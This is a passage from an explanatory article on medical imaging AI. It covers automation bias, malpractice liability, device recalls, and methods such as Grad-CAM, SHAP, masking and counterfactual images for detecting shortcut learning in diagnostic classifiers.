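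Newer studies mostly find the same tendency, but disagree about how well experience protects against it. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in the brain's arteries, on 20 MRI scans with and without AI. When the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 7 of 30 readings, down from 19 of 30 without AI. The number fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers. With 30 readings per group, the study is too small to rule out a small effect on the most experienced.

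How often a second reader corrects the AI also depends on the kind of error. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* found that the second reader corrected 63% of false alarms caused by large harmless calcium deposits (29 of 46), 46% of those caused by tiny ones (81 of 177), and 21% of those caused by benign masses (9 of 42). Benign masses probably look more like cancer than large calcium deposits do, so the reader may have been least able to correct the AI when the image was hardest to judge.

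AI can also make doctors more confident without making them look again. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiologists in training explained why they had revised their readings after seeing an AI's output. Those who changed a rating often did so because the AI had flagged something they had overlooked. Those who changed only their confidence mostly said they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement.

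Most of these newer results concern false alarms, which give a doctor a particular spot to check, whereas a model that misses a cancer doesn't mark it. Adding an explanation doesn't reliably help. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which systematically biased AI lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and image-based explanations did not significantly reduce that loss.

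### The legal risk of overruling a model

A doctor who suspects that a model is wrong has another reason to go along with it. If the doctor overrules the model and turns out to be mistaken, a jury may judge the doctor more harshly than if there had been no model.

*Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (Brown University, 2025) describes an experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues in which more than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors in two invented malpractice cases. In one case, a radiologist had missed bleeding in the brain. Just over 56% of participants sided with the patient when the case description didn't mention AI, and half did when an AI had also missed the bleed. When the AI had found it, 72.9% did, according to *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026), an article for the news site Axios. In the second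 case, the radiologist had missed a lung cancer, and 78.7% sided with the patient when the AI had found the cancer.

Jurors have some reason to treat the cases differently, because a radiologist who has seen a warning has more information than one who hasn't. But jurors hear only about warnings that proved correct, since a patient whose alarm was false has no missed diagnosis to sue over. The pneumothorax detector with a positive predictive value of 12.5% produces about seven false alarms for every correct one, so a radiologist who overrules it is usually right.

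Lawsuits over missed abnormalities were hard to defend long before AI could mark the abnormality on the image in advance. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin, who observed that once someone has pointed out an abnormality and lay jurors can see it, it is difficult to convince them that a trained radiologist should be excused for missing it.

Telling participants how often the AI was wrong reduced the effect. When both the AI and the radiologist had missed the bleed, half of participants sided with the patient, but only a third did so if they were told how often the AI's negative results were wrong. Participants who learned the AI's error rate were also less likely to rule against a radiologist who had disagreed with it, Bettelheim reports. A hospital can supply such figures only if it has measured them, and an overall error rate could mislead jurors if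 the patient belongs to a group for which the model is much less accurate.

The radiologist's workflow can also affect whether people side with the patient. In March 2026, the same team published a second experiment in *Nature Health*. The preprint, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, describes 282 participants who read about a brain bleed that the AI had flagged and the radiologist had dismissed. Among those told that the radiologist had looked at the scan once, after seeing the AI's result, 106 of 142 (75%) sided with the patient. Among those told that the radiologist had looked twice, before and after seeing the result, 74 of 140 (53%) did. The experiment can't separate the effect of a second look from the effect of forming an opinion before seeing the AI's result.

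Two readings take more time, and a radiologist who is short of time may find it safer to order another test. Doctors therefore have an incentive to act on false alarms from a model that relies on a shortcut, even when the image looks normal to them. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, warns in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that when the radiologist and the AI disagree, patients suffer the anxiety and discomfort of follow-up tests.

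The effect may not depend on lay juries. German courts usually rely on medical experts they appoint. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, gave an invented cancer-treatment case to 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors. In every version, the treatment harmed the patient. On a scale of 1 to 7, the German doctors rated a colleague's decision at 6.03 when the colleague had followed an AI's advice to give the standard dose, and at 5.31 when the colleague had rejected it. Both groups of laypeople also preferred the doctor who followed that advice.

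Part of that gap may reflect a preference for standard treatment that has nothing to do with AI. But the American participants also rated a non-standard dose higher when the AI had recommended it than when the doctor had chosen it against the AI's advice (5.16 versus 4.74). The German laypeople's ratings of those two versions did not differ significantly. When the AI recommended a non-standard dose, each of the three groups rated accepting and rejecting its advice similarly. The case involved a drug dose, so the result may not fully apply to reading scans.

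In November 2026, the AMA called for legislation to protect doctors from liability when an AI product they used as intended harms a patient (Bettelheim, 2026, *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*). NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice* reports that the policy also covers doctors who reject a model's recommendation. At present, a developer may be able to pass responsibility to doctors. In an Alabama case over a patient's death, the developer of a screening tool for heart abnormalities wasn't liable because its licence agreement left final medical decisions to doctors.

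### Recalls and injury reports

Errors that nobody notices don't lead to recalls or lawsuits, so public records cover only the failures someone has found, and even those records are hard to interpret.

Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, examined 950 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared for sale. Sixty of them (6.3%) had a total of 182 recalls. Manufacturers attributed 109 of the recalls, covering 935,063 units, to diagnostic or measurement errors. Only 3.4% of the devices had a recall within a year of clearance, but those early recalls made up 79 of the 182 (43%), which the researchers put at about double the rate for all devices cleared by the same route.

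Most AI devices reach the American market through that route, known as 510(k). It requires a manufacturer to show that a product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, but doesn't require a prospective test on patients. Lee and colleagues found that devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjusting for the type of company, the medical specialty and the year of clearance. The US health department was "not able to confirm" the study's numbers, a spokesperson told Healthcare Brew.

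A later study suggests that many recalls have little to do with what a model has learned. In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that 43 of 903 devices had been recalled. Manufacturers had recalled 12.1% of products that combine software with hardware, but only 2.1% of software-only products. The most commonly reported problems among the recalled devices were with how people used the product (12 devices), how the software operated (11) and what it output (10). The recall rate was 7.8% for devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% for devices with one. For devices with no information on whether a study was done, the estimated increase in risk after adjustment was small and uncertain (hazard ratio 1.39, 95% credible interval 0.84 to 3.52).

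The FDA also collects reports of malfunctions and injuries. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite an analysis of 266 reports on machine-learning devices, of which 16% (about 43) described harm and 4% described near misses. Nobody knows how many patients the devices had served, so the number of harm reports can't be turned into a rate. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* examined the same FDA database for devices authorised from 2010 to 2023. It found that much of the information was missing, and much of the rest was inaccurate, vague or misleading. The reports contain nothing about the size, origin or representativeness of a model's training data, where an investigator would look for the source of a shortcut.

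Reports of device malfunctions and injuries can establish little about cause, as the TruDi Navigation System shows. Surgeons use it to see where their instruments are during sinus operations. In the device's first three years or so on the market, the FDA received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. Reuters reported in February 2026 that the agency had received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events after the device's seller added AI in 2021. At least ten people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025. Most of the cases allegedly involved wrong information about the position of an instrument inside the patient's head. Two patients who had strokes have sued.

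Integra LifeSciences, which now owns the product, says there is "no credible evidence" of a causal connection between the device or its AI and any alleged injury. It points out that the reports show only that a TruDi system was in use when something went wrong, and FDA reports cannot prove more than that. The AI might have caused the increase, but so might more operations, more willingness to report, or another change to the product. To find out, investigators would need the number of operations before and after the AI was added, and records of what the system displayed during each one.

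An external test of a model already in use can give firmer numbers. The best-known example doesn't involve images. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) examined software that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of American hospitals had installed the software, which was made by Epic Systems, a supplier of electronic patient records. Its AUC was 0.63 across 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, while the company had reported 0.76 to 0.83. It missed 1,709 of 2,552 patients with sepsis (67%), although it raised alerts for 18% of all stays.

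This study has the denominator that the FDA reports lack, but it doesn't measure injuries either. Doctors had recognised sepsis in many of the 1,709 patients without the software's help. The software did identify 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time. The low AUC doesn't by itself show that the model had learned a shortcut.

Shortcuts are especially unlikely to show up in any of these records. When a model misses a collapsed lung because the image shows no chest drain, the error looks like an ordinary missed diagnosis. Finding the cause would require comparing many such cases or testing the model directly. The lack of confirmed injuries from shortcuts is therefore weak evidence that they do no harm. The recall figures also don't support a claim that shortcuts have injured many people.

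### How many errors do doctors make without AI?

Whether patients would be better off without a model matters more than how many errors it makes. Radiologists also miss many findings. *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* examined 3,902 emergency scans for bleeding in the brain. The researchers reviewed every scan on which the readers or programs disagreed or suspected a bleed, and confirmed 176 cases. An AI program flagged at least 24 of these (14%) that the first radiologist had missed. A second radiologist found 16 of those 24 but missed the other eight.

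The true number may be higher, because nobody reviewed the 3,517 scans that both radiologists and all three programs had classified as negative. The 24 cases are also the combined total from three products, so a hospital that bought only one might recover fewer.

Radiologists' reports can also make a model look worse than it is. *Prospective Diagnostic Accuracy and Technical Feasibility of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Rib Fracture Detection* re-examined 11 cases in which an AI had flagged a rib fracture that the radiologist's report didn't mention. CT scans confirmed seven of the fractures, all of which had been counted as false alarms. The researchers chose these cases as illustrations, so the proportion doesn't apply to all disagreements.

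These studies show that AI can find disease that doctors miss, but not how many errors doctors would make after seeing the AI's answers. Randomised screening trials test that more directly. Some patients can be worse off even when the total number of errors falls. Suppose doctors in the invented screening programme, working without the model, would find 80% of the cancers both in patients with the cue and in patients without it, or 480 of the 600 in total. The model finds 527, which is 47 more. But among the 60 patients without the cue, it finds only 30 cancers, while the doctors would find 48.

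A screening programme could reasonably prefer the model if those were the only two choices. If its staff knew which cue the model relied on, they could use the model for the 540 patients whose images show that cue and have doctors read the other 60 images unaided. On the same assumptions, they would find 545 cancers.

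## Which parts of an image does a prediction depend on?

Hospital staff can work around a model's weak spot only if they know which cue the model relies on. Researchers look for that cue by computing a heat map, also called an attribution map, or by altering part of the image and seeing whether the prediction changes. Heat maps are quick to produce and don't require a guess about what the cue might be, but altering the image gives better evidence.

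### How a heat map is computed

The simplest heat map is the gradient map. Before a classifier gives a probability, it computes a score for each class. The gradient map assigns to each pixel i the value

wᵢ = ∂S / ∂xᵢ

where S is the score for a class such as pneumonia, and xᵢ is the pixel's brightness. The value is the rate at which the score would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. *Generalizable deep learning model for early Alzheimer’s disease detection from structural MRIs* used such maps on a network that sorts brain scans into normal, mildly impaired and Alzheimer's. The researchers combined the maps from all the test scans and ranked brain regions by a normalised count of the points with large gradients.

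A gradient shows how the score responds to a tiny change in the image, not how it would change if a whole feature, such as a side marker, disappeared.

Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju and colleagues introduced in 2017, uses the network's internal values instead of pixels. A convolutional network, the most common kind of image classifier, contains many feature maps, which are grids of numbers that are high wherever a certain pattern occurs. Grad-CAM computes the gradient of the class score with respect to every cell of a feature map and averages those gradients into one weight for the whole map:

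αₖ = average of ∂S / ∂Aₖ(i, j) over all cells

It then multiplies each feature map by its weight, adds the results and replaces negative values with zero:

heat(i, j) = max(0, Σₖ αₖ Aₖ(i, j))

The table shows an invented example with two 2-by-2 feature maps. The gradients average 0.5 for the first map and −1.0 for the second.

| Cell | Map 1 | Gradient, map 1 | Map 2 | Gradient, map 2 | 0.5 × map 1 − 1.0 × map 2 | Heat |
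|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 0.7 | 0 | −0.8 | 2 | 2 |
| Top right | 2 | 0.3 | 1 | −1.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 0.4 | 3 | −1.1 | −3 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 2 | 0.6 | 0 | −0.9 | 1 | 1 |

The heat map marks the top left strongly and the bottom right weakly. The bottom left holds the strongest evidence in the image, but it is blank because that evidence counts against the disease. The top right is blank because evidence for and against the disease cancels out there. So the network may have used an area that Grad-CAM leaves blank. If a network treats one hospital's side marker as a sign of health, the map for "disease" won't show the marker, though a map for "healthy" might.

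Grad-CAM is also coarse and, as *OculusNet* points out, doesn't work pixel by pixel. In a common design that takes images of 224 by 224 pixels, the last feature maps have only 7 by 7 cells, so each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels. Software usually stretches this grid into a smooth picture, which makes the map look more precise than it is.

### Why two methods can disagree about one prediction

A third method, SHAP, divides the image into patches, hides many combinations of them, and scores each patch by its average effect on the output. The idea comes from game theory, where the same average is one way to divide winnings among players who cooperated.

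Suppose a detector can use either cloudy lungs or a hospital's marker. Let a and b measure how clearly each appears, from 0 to 1, and let the score be the smaller of 1 and a + b. In an image that clearly shows both, a + b is 2 and the score is 1. A slight change to either feature leaves the score at 1, so the gradient map is blank in both places. SHAP averages each feature's contribution over the two orders in which the features could be added. Whichever comes first raises the score from 0 to 1 and the second adds nothing, so each gets a credit of 0.5.

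Both maps are calculated correctly. The gradient measures sensitivity to small changes, while SHAP divides up the whole score. But neither map shows the most important fact about this detector, that the marker alone is enough for a positive result. To find that out, someone has to hide the lungs and see that the score stays at 1.

### How heat maps fare in tests

A useful heat map must depend on what the network has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether heat maps do by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting with the layer nearest the output. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that describes the network should change. They also trained networks on randomly shuffled labels and compared their maps with those from networks trained on the correct labels.

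The gradient map and Grad-CAM passed these tests. Guided Backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM failed. Guided Backpropagation is a variant of the gradient map that discards negative signals as they pass back through the network. The maps from both failed methods still traced the outlines of objects after the upper layers were given random weights. A viewer could easily believe the network had recognised the object, when the map was acting much like an edge detector. Passing is only a minimum requirement, because a map can change with the weights and still mark the wrong places.

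Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2021) applied this random-weights check and three others to eight methods in *Assessing the Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*. They used two public collections of chest X-rays, one with outlines of collapsed lungs and one with boxes around pneumonia. The other three checks were how well each map located the disease, whether it stayed similar when they retrained the same network, and whether it did so for a network of a different design. All eight methods failed at least one check. Five failed the random-weights check on the collapsed-lung images but only two failed it on the pneumonia images, so a method that passes on one task may fail on another.

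The team measured how well each map located disease using the area under the precision-recall curve, which rises when a map marks more of the diseased pixels and fewer healthy ones, and reaches 1 for a perfect map. The eight methods scored between 0.024 and 0.224 for collapsed lungs, compared with 0.404 for a network trained to draw the outline. For pneumonia they scored between 0.160 and 0.519, compared with 0.596 for a network trained to draw boxes. The comparison favours the specialised networks because they were trained on where the disease was, while the classifiers were trained only on whether it was present. But it shows that a hospital wanting software to locate a finding should buy software trained for that.

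Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2022) found a similar gap in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, which compared seven methods with a radiologist on ten findings. Grad-CAM generally located the findings best, but all seven methods did significantly worse than the radiologist. Grad-CAM fell furthest behind on findings that were small or had complicated shapes.

The results can be worse for three-dimensional scans. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, a radiologist graded 150 Grad-CAM maps from a three-dimensional network, 50 from each of three datasets. Only 37 marked a slice that contained the lesion, and none marked the lesion's core. The paper proposes a competing method, so its authors had a reason to want Grad-CAM to do badly, but the radiologist didn't know which method had produced each map.

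If a map misses the tumour, a test of location cannot show whether the map is wrong or the network used something else. An accurate map of a network that relies on a shortcut should miss the disease. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers need a network whose shortcut they already know.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) built such networks for *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They added artificial signals to training images, including X-rays, so that the signals predicted the label, and confirmed that the resulting networks relied on them. Some signals were easy to see, such as a tag in the image, and others were not, such as a slight blur of the background. The explanation methods they tested were ineffective at revealing the shortcut to someone who didn't know what to look for, especially when the signal was hard to see.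 Heat maps could also suggest that a network used a signal when it didn't.

Heat maps are appealing mainly because they might reveal a cue that nobody suspected. They have helped to do so, as in the COVID-19 audit, where they drew attention to side markers. But those markers were visible and far from the lungs, and the team confirmed its suspicion by swapping them.

### When the map marks the right organ

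A map that marks the lung does not show which feature there affected the prediction, which is what the doctor wants to know. A chest drain crosses the lung, so a network that recognises drains would produce much the same map as one that recognises collapsed lungs. The texture a scanner gives an image also covers the lungs. In the pneumonia study by Zech and colleagues, most regions of an X-ray were each enough to identify the hospital.

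*Mask of Truth* gives an example from glaucoma, an eye disease that damages the optic nerve. To check for it, doctors compare the size of the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, with that of the cup, the hollow in the disc's centre. The size of the disc alone isn't a sign of glaucoma. The researchers trained networks on 1,345 retinal photographs and found nothing suspicious at first. Networks trained and tested on whole photographs had an AUC of 0.68, those that saw only the disc had 0.78, and those that saw everything except the disc were close to chance, at 0.58.

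To test whether disc size affected the predictions, the team then slightly enlarged the visible area in the disc-only images of glaucoma cases, leaving the other images unchanged. The AUC rose to 1.0, so the networks had evidently learned to treat a larger disc as glaucoma. SHAP maps of whole photographs marked the disc, which looked medically correct, but a network that measured only the disc's size could produce the same map. Because disc size varies between populations, such a network could do worse for groups that were rare in its training data. The size test used networks trained on altered photographs, so it doesn't prove that a network trained on whole photographs makes the same mistake.

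In some networks, even the marked location is hard to interpret. In *Beyond Classification*, Bai, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and repeatedly passes information between them. It classified lesions reliably on breast ultrasound images, but the patches most similar to its summary of the image could lie outside the lesion. A convolutional network's highest-scoring regions tended to be on the lesion. Bai, Xu and colleagues conclude that the transformer relied on the background. That may be right, but after several rounds of passing information, a background patch can hold information that came from the lesion. To test their conclusion, they would have to change the background and see whether the diagnosis changes.

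### Hiding part of the image

The most direct change is to cover part of the image. For its main experiment, *Mask of Truth* used 93,203 chest X-rays from the Spanish PadChest collection, with lung outlines drawn by software. The team trained separate networks on whole images, images with the lungs blacked out, and images showing only the lungs. Each kind of covered image came in two versions, one following the exact outline of the lungs and one using a rectangle around them.

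The networks could still predict the labels without the lungs, even though they should have failed. When the team removed the whole rectangle and trained and tested the networks on only the margins, the AUC was at least 0.85 for pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) and at least 0.74 for pneumonia. A simple formula using only the patient's birth year, sex and the direction of the X-ray beam reached 0.72 for effusion and 0.60 for pneumonia. The margins therefore contained information about the label beyond those three facts.

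This shows that a shortcut was available, but not that a normally trained network used it. To check whether one did, the team tested the networks trained on whole images. The *Mask of Truth* preprint reports that these networks had an AUC for effusion of 0.86 when the lungs were missing and 0.47, about the same as guessing, when only the lungs were visible. For each of the other four conditions, they also did better without the lungs than with only the lungs.

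Part of this result has at least two innocent explanations. Fluid collects in the space around the lungs, so an exact lung outline can leave some of it visible after the lungs are removed. When the team kept the whole rectangle instead of the exact outline, the AUC for effusion rose from 0.47 to 0.91. The networks' training data also contained no images of lungs isolated on a black background, which could by itself make their predictions less accurate. Networks trained on such images did well on them, so the images contained usable information, although some of it may have come from the shape of the lung outline.

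The researchers therefore asked a radiology resident with five years of experience to read 75 images, some whole and some masked. In the images without lungs, 35 conditions were present, and the resident found two. One was an enlarged heart, which was still visible. If the networks were using ordinary medical signs in the margins, the resident should have found more of the conditions. The margins may still contain faint signs of disease that doctors don't use. The resident also found whole images difficult, partly because nobody told him the direction of the X-ray beam, so one reader's failure is only moderate evidence that the margins lack ordinary medical signs.

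SHAP suggested that, for an enlarged heart, the networks used both the heart and the patient's pacemaker, when there was one. A pacemaker is a treatment cue like the chest drain, and it's easy to recognise on a map. When the lungs were missing, SHAP marked areas near the edge of the image as important, with no visible reason why. SHAP can't help much with a cue such as scanner noise, which covers the whole image.

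### Swapping patches

Blacking out a region removes information, but it also adds a black shape with sharp edges. Researchers can partly avoid this by replacing the region with the same region from another X-ray. The edited image then has a real marker or shoulder in roughly the right place and is otherwise unchanged.

The new patch can still leave a visible seam, and pasting anything into an image might change the output. The solution is to paste in many random patches of the same size and see how often they have at least as much effect as the suspected cue. If r of N random patches do, then

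p = (1 + r) / (1 + N)

In the COVID-19 audit, four of the 1,000 random patches raised the negative image's score more than the marker did, so p = 5/1,001, or about 0.005.

To find out how often markers determine a diagnosis, a developer would have to repeat the swap across the test set and count how many predictions cross the threshold. The method also works only when the suspected feature fits in a patch, as markers, drains and pacemakers do, so it can't test the effect of brightness or of the texture a scanner gives its images.

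### Generating an altered image

Image-generating networks can make changes that cut and paste can't, such as making a lung slightly cloudier. The result is a counterfactual image, a version of the original altered so that the classifier's prediction changes. In *GANterfactual*, Mertes, Huber and colleagues (2022) contrast counterfactual images with highlighting regions, and argue that the images are especially useful in medicine, where the important information is often in the texture or structure of the tissue. For example, a counterfactual image can show that a patch of lung marked by a heat map would have to be darker for the prediction to change to healthy.

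It would be easy to change the prediction by adjusting the pixels directly. The trouble is that networks often change their answer after adjustments too faint for a person to see, and the altered image would then look the same as the original. A generator prevents this by allowing only changes that produce a plausible image. In one common approach, one network compresses the image into a short list of numbers, z, and another network, D, rebuilds the image from that list. Researchers then shift the list in the direction that changes the classifier's output f most quickly:

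z′ = z + λ · ∂f(D(z)) / ∂z

A positive λ makes the disease look more likely, and a negative λ makes it look less likely. D turns z′ back into an image.

*Development of a deep learning method to identify acute ischaemic stroke lesions* uses a method of this kind on brain CT scans. The researchers altered scans with a stroke lesion until the predicted probability of a lesion fell below 0.01, then subtracted each altered scan from the original to find the points that had changed most. This subtraction turns the counterfactual back into a heat map, which no longer shows what the change looked like.

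Newer generators use diffusion, which builds an image by removing random noise step by step. In *Development and validation of an AI algorithm*, a disease classifier guides this process to add signs of disease to healthy retinal images, or remove them from diseased ones, while keeping the pattern of blood vessels that makes the eye recognisable. Experts judged the results realistic. *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging*, a survey, describes similar work on brain MRI in which the patterns a generator added or removed correlated highly with known patterns of disease.

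### The audit of skin-lesion classifiers

*Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers* (DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, 2023) makes the most detailed use of generated images to look for shortcuts. The team included all three researchers from the COVID-19 audit. The paper examines five classifiers that distinguish melanoma from harmless lesions that resemble it. Two were smartphone apps, Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection. The others were DeepDerm, ModelDerm and a winning entry in a melanoma competition run by two imaging societies.

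The team trained generators to alter skin images so that a given classifier would change its prediction. For each original, the generators produced one version that the classifier rated as more benign and another that it rated as more malignant. Both versions showed the same lesion on the same patch of skin, so any consistent difference between them might be a feature the classifier used. The images included ordinary photographs and dermoscopic images, which doctors take through a magnifying instrument.

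Dermatologists then compared the versions and described the differences in medical terms. A computer scientist might see only that a lesion had become darker and less even, but a dermatologist can tell whether the change resembles a recognised sign of melanoma. From these descriptions of many images, the team could see which features tended to change with each classifier's prediction.

The classifiers responded to some medical features, including patterns of pigment in the lesion that dermatologists also use to recognise melanoma. They also responded to undesirable features, including the texture of the skin around the lesion and the colour balance of the whole image. Colour balance depends on the camera and the lighting, so a classifier that responds to it could change its prediction when the same patient takes another photograph in another room.

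The texture of the surrounding skin is harder to classify. Years of sun exposure roughen the skin and raise the risk of melanoma, so texture may indicate a patient's risk, as age does. But it doesn't help a doctor decide which of several moles on the same back to remove, and make-up or blur could change how it looks in a photograph.

These findings would be hard to obtain from heat maps. A map could mark the skin around the lesion without showing that the skin's texture mattered, and it couldn't usefully mark colour balance, which affects every pixel. The audit also found that the classifiers used medical and undesirable features together, so the word "shortcut" describes only part of their behaviour. It identifies features that influence the classifiers, but a developer would still need to measure how many diagnoses would change without the undesirable ones.

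### What can go wrong with altered images

An altered image that looks normal to a person may still contain faint traces of the generator, such as a slight loss of fine detail, and a classifier may respond to those traces. Researchers can check for this by passing an image through the generator without requesting any change. If the classifier's output changes anyway, the generator is affecting the result, and researchers should compare the counterfactual with the rebuilt image instead of the original.

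*Ethical Considerations on Artificial Intelligence, Health and Health Care* lists the requirements for a safe and meaningful counterfactual. The counterfactual should be physiologically plausible, stay close to the original image, change few things and be faithful to the model it explains. These requirements can conflict. A plausible image of heart failure may need several changes at once, such as a larger heart and more fluid, and then nobody can tell which one changed the prediction.

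The generator may also add changes that the classifier ignores. If most patients with an enlarged heart in its training data have a pacemaker, the generator may draw a pacemaker whenever it enlarges a heart. An observer would wrongly conclude that the classifier relies on pacemakers. The generated images in the COVID-19 audit had this ambiguity, since both the lungs and the markers often changed.

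One remedy is to limit which parts of the image the generator can change. *Mask of Truth* describes a method by Pérez-García and colleagues in which the user specifies one area to change and another to preserve. Another remedy is to use the generated image only to identify features that may affect the prediction, then change each one separately in the original. Colour balance is easy to test this way because a developer can shift the colours of every test photograph by a fixed amount, without a generator, and count the diagnoses that change.

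### Looking for shortcuts across a dataset

Examining images one at a time is slow, and people tend to remember the striking ones. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) presents OSCAR, a method that summarises heat maps over a whole test set. It starts from a suspected cue, such as the patient's sex, and compares three networks. The first is the disease detector under examination. The second detects the same disease but was trained on data in which it was equally common in both sexes. The third predicts sex.

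OSCAR divides every heat map into regions, ranks the regions by importance in each image and takes the median rank of each region over the test set. Each network then has a single list that ranks the regions of a typical image. If the detector relies on sex, its list should resemble that of the sex network. But the two lists might also be similar because both networks use the middle of the chest, so OSCAR measures the similarity that remains after accounting for the balanced detector. This is a partial correlation:

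r(T,S given B) = (r(T,S) − r(T,B) · r(S,B)) / √((1 − r(T,B)²)(1 − r(S,B)²))

Suppose the detector being tested (T) and the sex network (S) each have a correlation of 0.6 with the balanced detector (B). If the correlation between T and S is 0.36, their partial correlation controlling for B is zero, because B accounts for all of their similarity. If the correlation between T and S is 0.8, the partial correlation is 0.69, and something other than B must account for most of the similarity.

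The team tested OSCAR on detectors with a deliberate shortcut. One training set had 10,000 chest X-rays from CheXpert: 4,975 of women with an effusion, 4,975 of men without one, 25 of women without one and 25 of men with one. The partial correlation was about 0.9 for one network design and about 0.8 for another. It fell towards zero as the team added more images from the two smaller groups.

OSCAR also distinguished the information a detector relied on from the information it only encoded. In the first design, a simple classifier could read the patient's sex from the detector's internal values with an AUC of 0.924 when the detector was trained on the skewed data and 0.909 when its training was balanced. That small difference would not have been enough to identify which detector had the shortcut, but the two detectors differed greatly in their OSCAR results and in their accuracy in the worst-affected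 group.

The evidence is still a correlation between the locations that heat maps highlight. A detector could use the lower chest because fluid collects there, while the sex network uses it because of breast tissue. The balanced detector should account for this, but only to the extent that its heat maps are accurate and it has no shortcuts of its own. The significance test shuffles the regions as if they were independent, but neighbouring regions usually have similar values, so its p-values are probably too small.

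Achara and colleagues also tested whether the regions mattered by turning down the detector's internal values in the regions linked to sex and turning up those linked to the task. When the task was to recognise blond hair in photographs of faces, accuracy in the worst-affected group rose from 20.8% to 74.8% in one network. Maps with the same values in shuffled positions left it at about 21%. On chest X-rays, accuracy in the worst-affected group rose only from 25.9% to 30.3% in one network design and fell from 34.6% to 33.4% in the other. OSCAR evidently found the right places in the faces, but the evidence for the X-rays is much weaker. The team suggests that one map can't fit every patient because effusions appear in different places.

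*Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same group, addresses that problem by computing the comparison separately for each image, then looking for patterns that recur in some of the images. It describes each image as a mixture of eight patterns, each with one map of regions linked to the suspected cue and another of regions linked to the task. In chest X-rays, the regions linked to sex were mostly around the shadow of the breast or in lower areas outside the lungs, while the regions linked to effusion were in the lungs.

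The patterns also helped find errors. The researchers estimated each pattern's error rate on half of the test images, then used those rates to rank the other half by risk of error. In all five datasets, the 20% of images ranked riskiest contained well over 20% of the errors. A hospital investigating a model could use this ranking to decide which images a doctor should review first.

To check whether the networks used the marked regions, the team hid 32 marked squares out of the 256 in each image and compared the results with those from hiding random squares. The table gives the results for effusion in chest X-rays, based on the maps of the recurring patterns. The accuracy gap is the difference between the highest and lowest accuracy among the four combinations of sex and diagnosis.

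| Network | Squares hidden | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | Change in accuracy gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer | Linked to sex | +1.1 | −7.3 |
| Vision transformer | Linked to effusion | −11.3 | +21.4 |
| Vision transformer | Random | −6.5 | +23.2 |
| Convolutional network | Linked to sex | +0.5 | −5.9 |
| Convolutional network | Linked to effusion | −4.0 | +5.4 |
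| Convolutional network | Random | −1.5 | −5.7 |

For the vision transformer, hiding the squares linked to sex made the detector slightly more accurate and fairer, while hiding random squares made it considerably worse. This is good evidence that the map had marked regions that contributed to the detector's errors. For the convolutional network, hiding random squares narrowed the fairness gap almost as much as hiding the chosen ones. The narrower gap is therefore weak evidence that the map was right, although without the random control it would have looked as convincing as the transformer's result.

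Hiding random squares can do this much damage partly because an image full of holes is unlike those the network was trained on. When Achara and colleagues used a finer grid, hiding random squares sometimes did more damage than hiding the chosen ones. They accept that, for this reason, such tests are not conclusive.

The method also did poorly when the cue had no particular location. In Camelyon17, a collection of lymph-node tissue from five medical centres, the suspected cue was the centre the tissue came from, which affects the stain and the scanner. Hiding the squares linked to the medical centre lowered accuracy by about four percentage points in both networks and widened the gap by eight to ten points. A stain colours the whole slide, so the remaining squares still identify the medical centre, and the hidden ones may have contained the tumour.

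For both OSCAR and its successor, someone must name the suspected cue and record it for enough patients to train a network to recognise it. Achara and colleagues suggest first using software to find groups of images with many prediction errors, then looking for what those images have in common and testing each candidate cue separately. This could uncover a cue nobody had suspected, provided that someone can recognise it in the images or that it appears in the hospital's records.

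## Can a network's internal features be read and corrected?

A heat map describes a prediction in terms of image regions. Researchers can also examine the values a network computes between the image and the answer. From these they can identify many of the properties the network encodes, and they can often make it rely less on a cue they have already named. They have had much less success finding cues that nobody suspected.

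### Probes and concept directions

Several studies described above used a probe to read the hospital, the country or the patient's sex from a network's internal values. If z is the list of internal values at one layer for one image, a linear probe computes

probability = σ(w · z + b)

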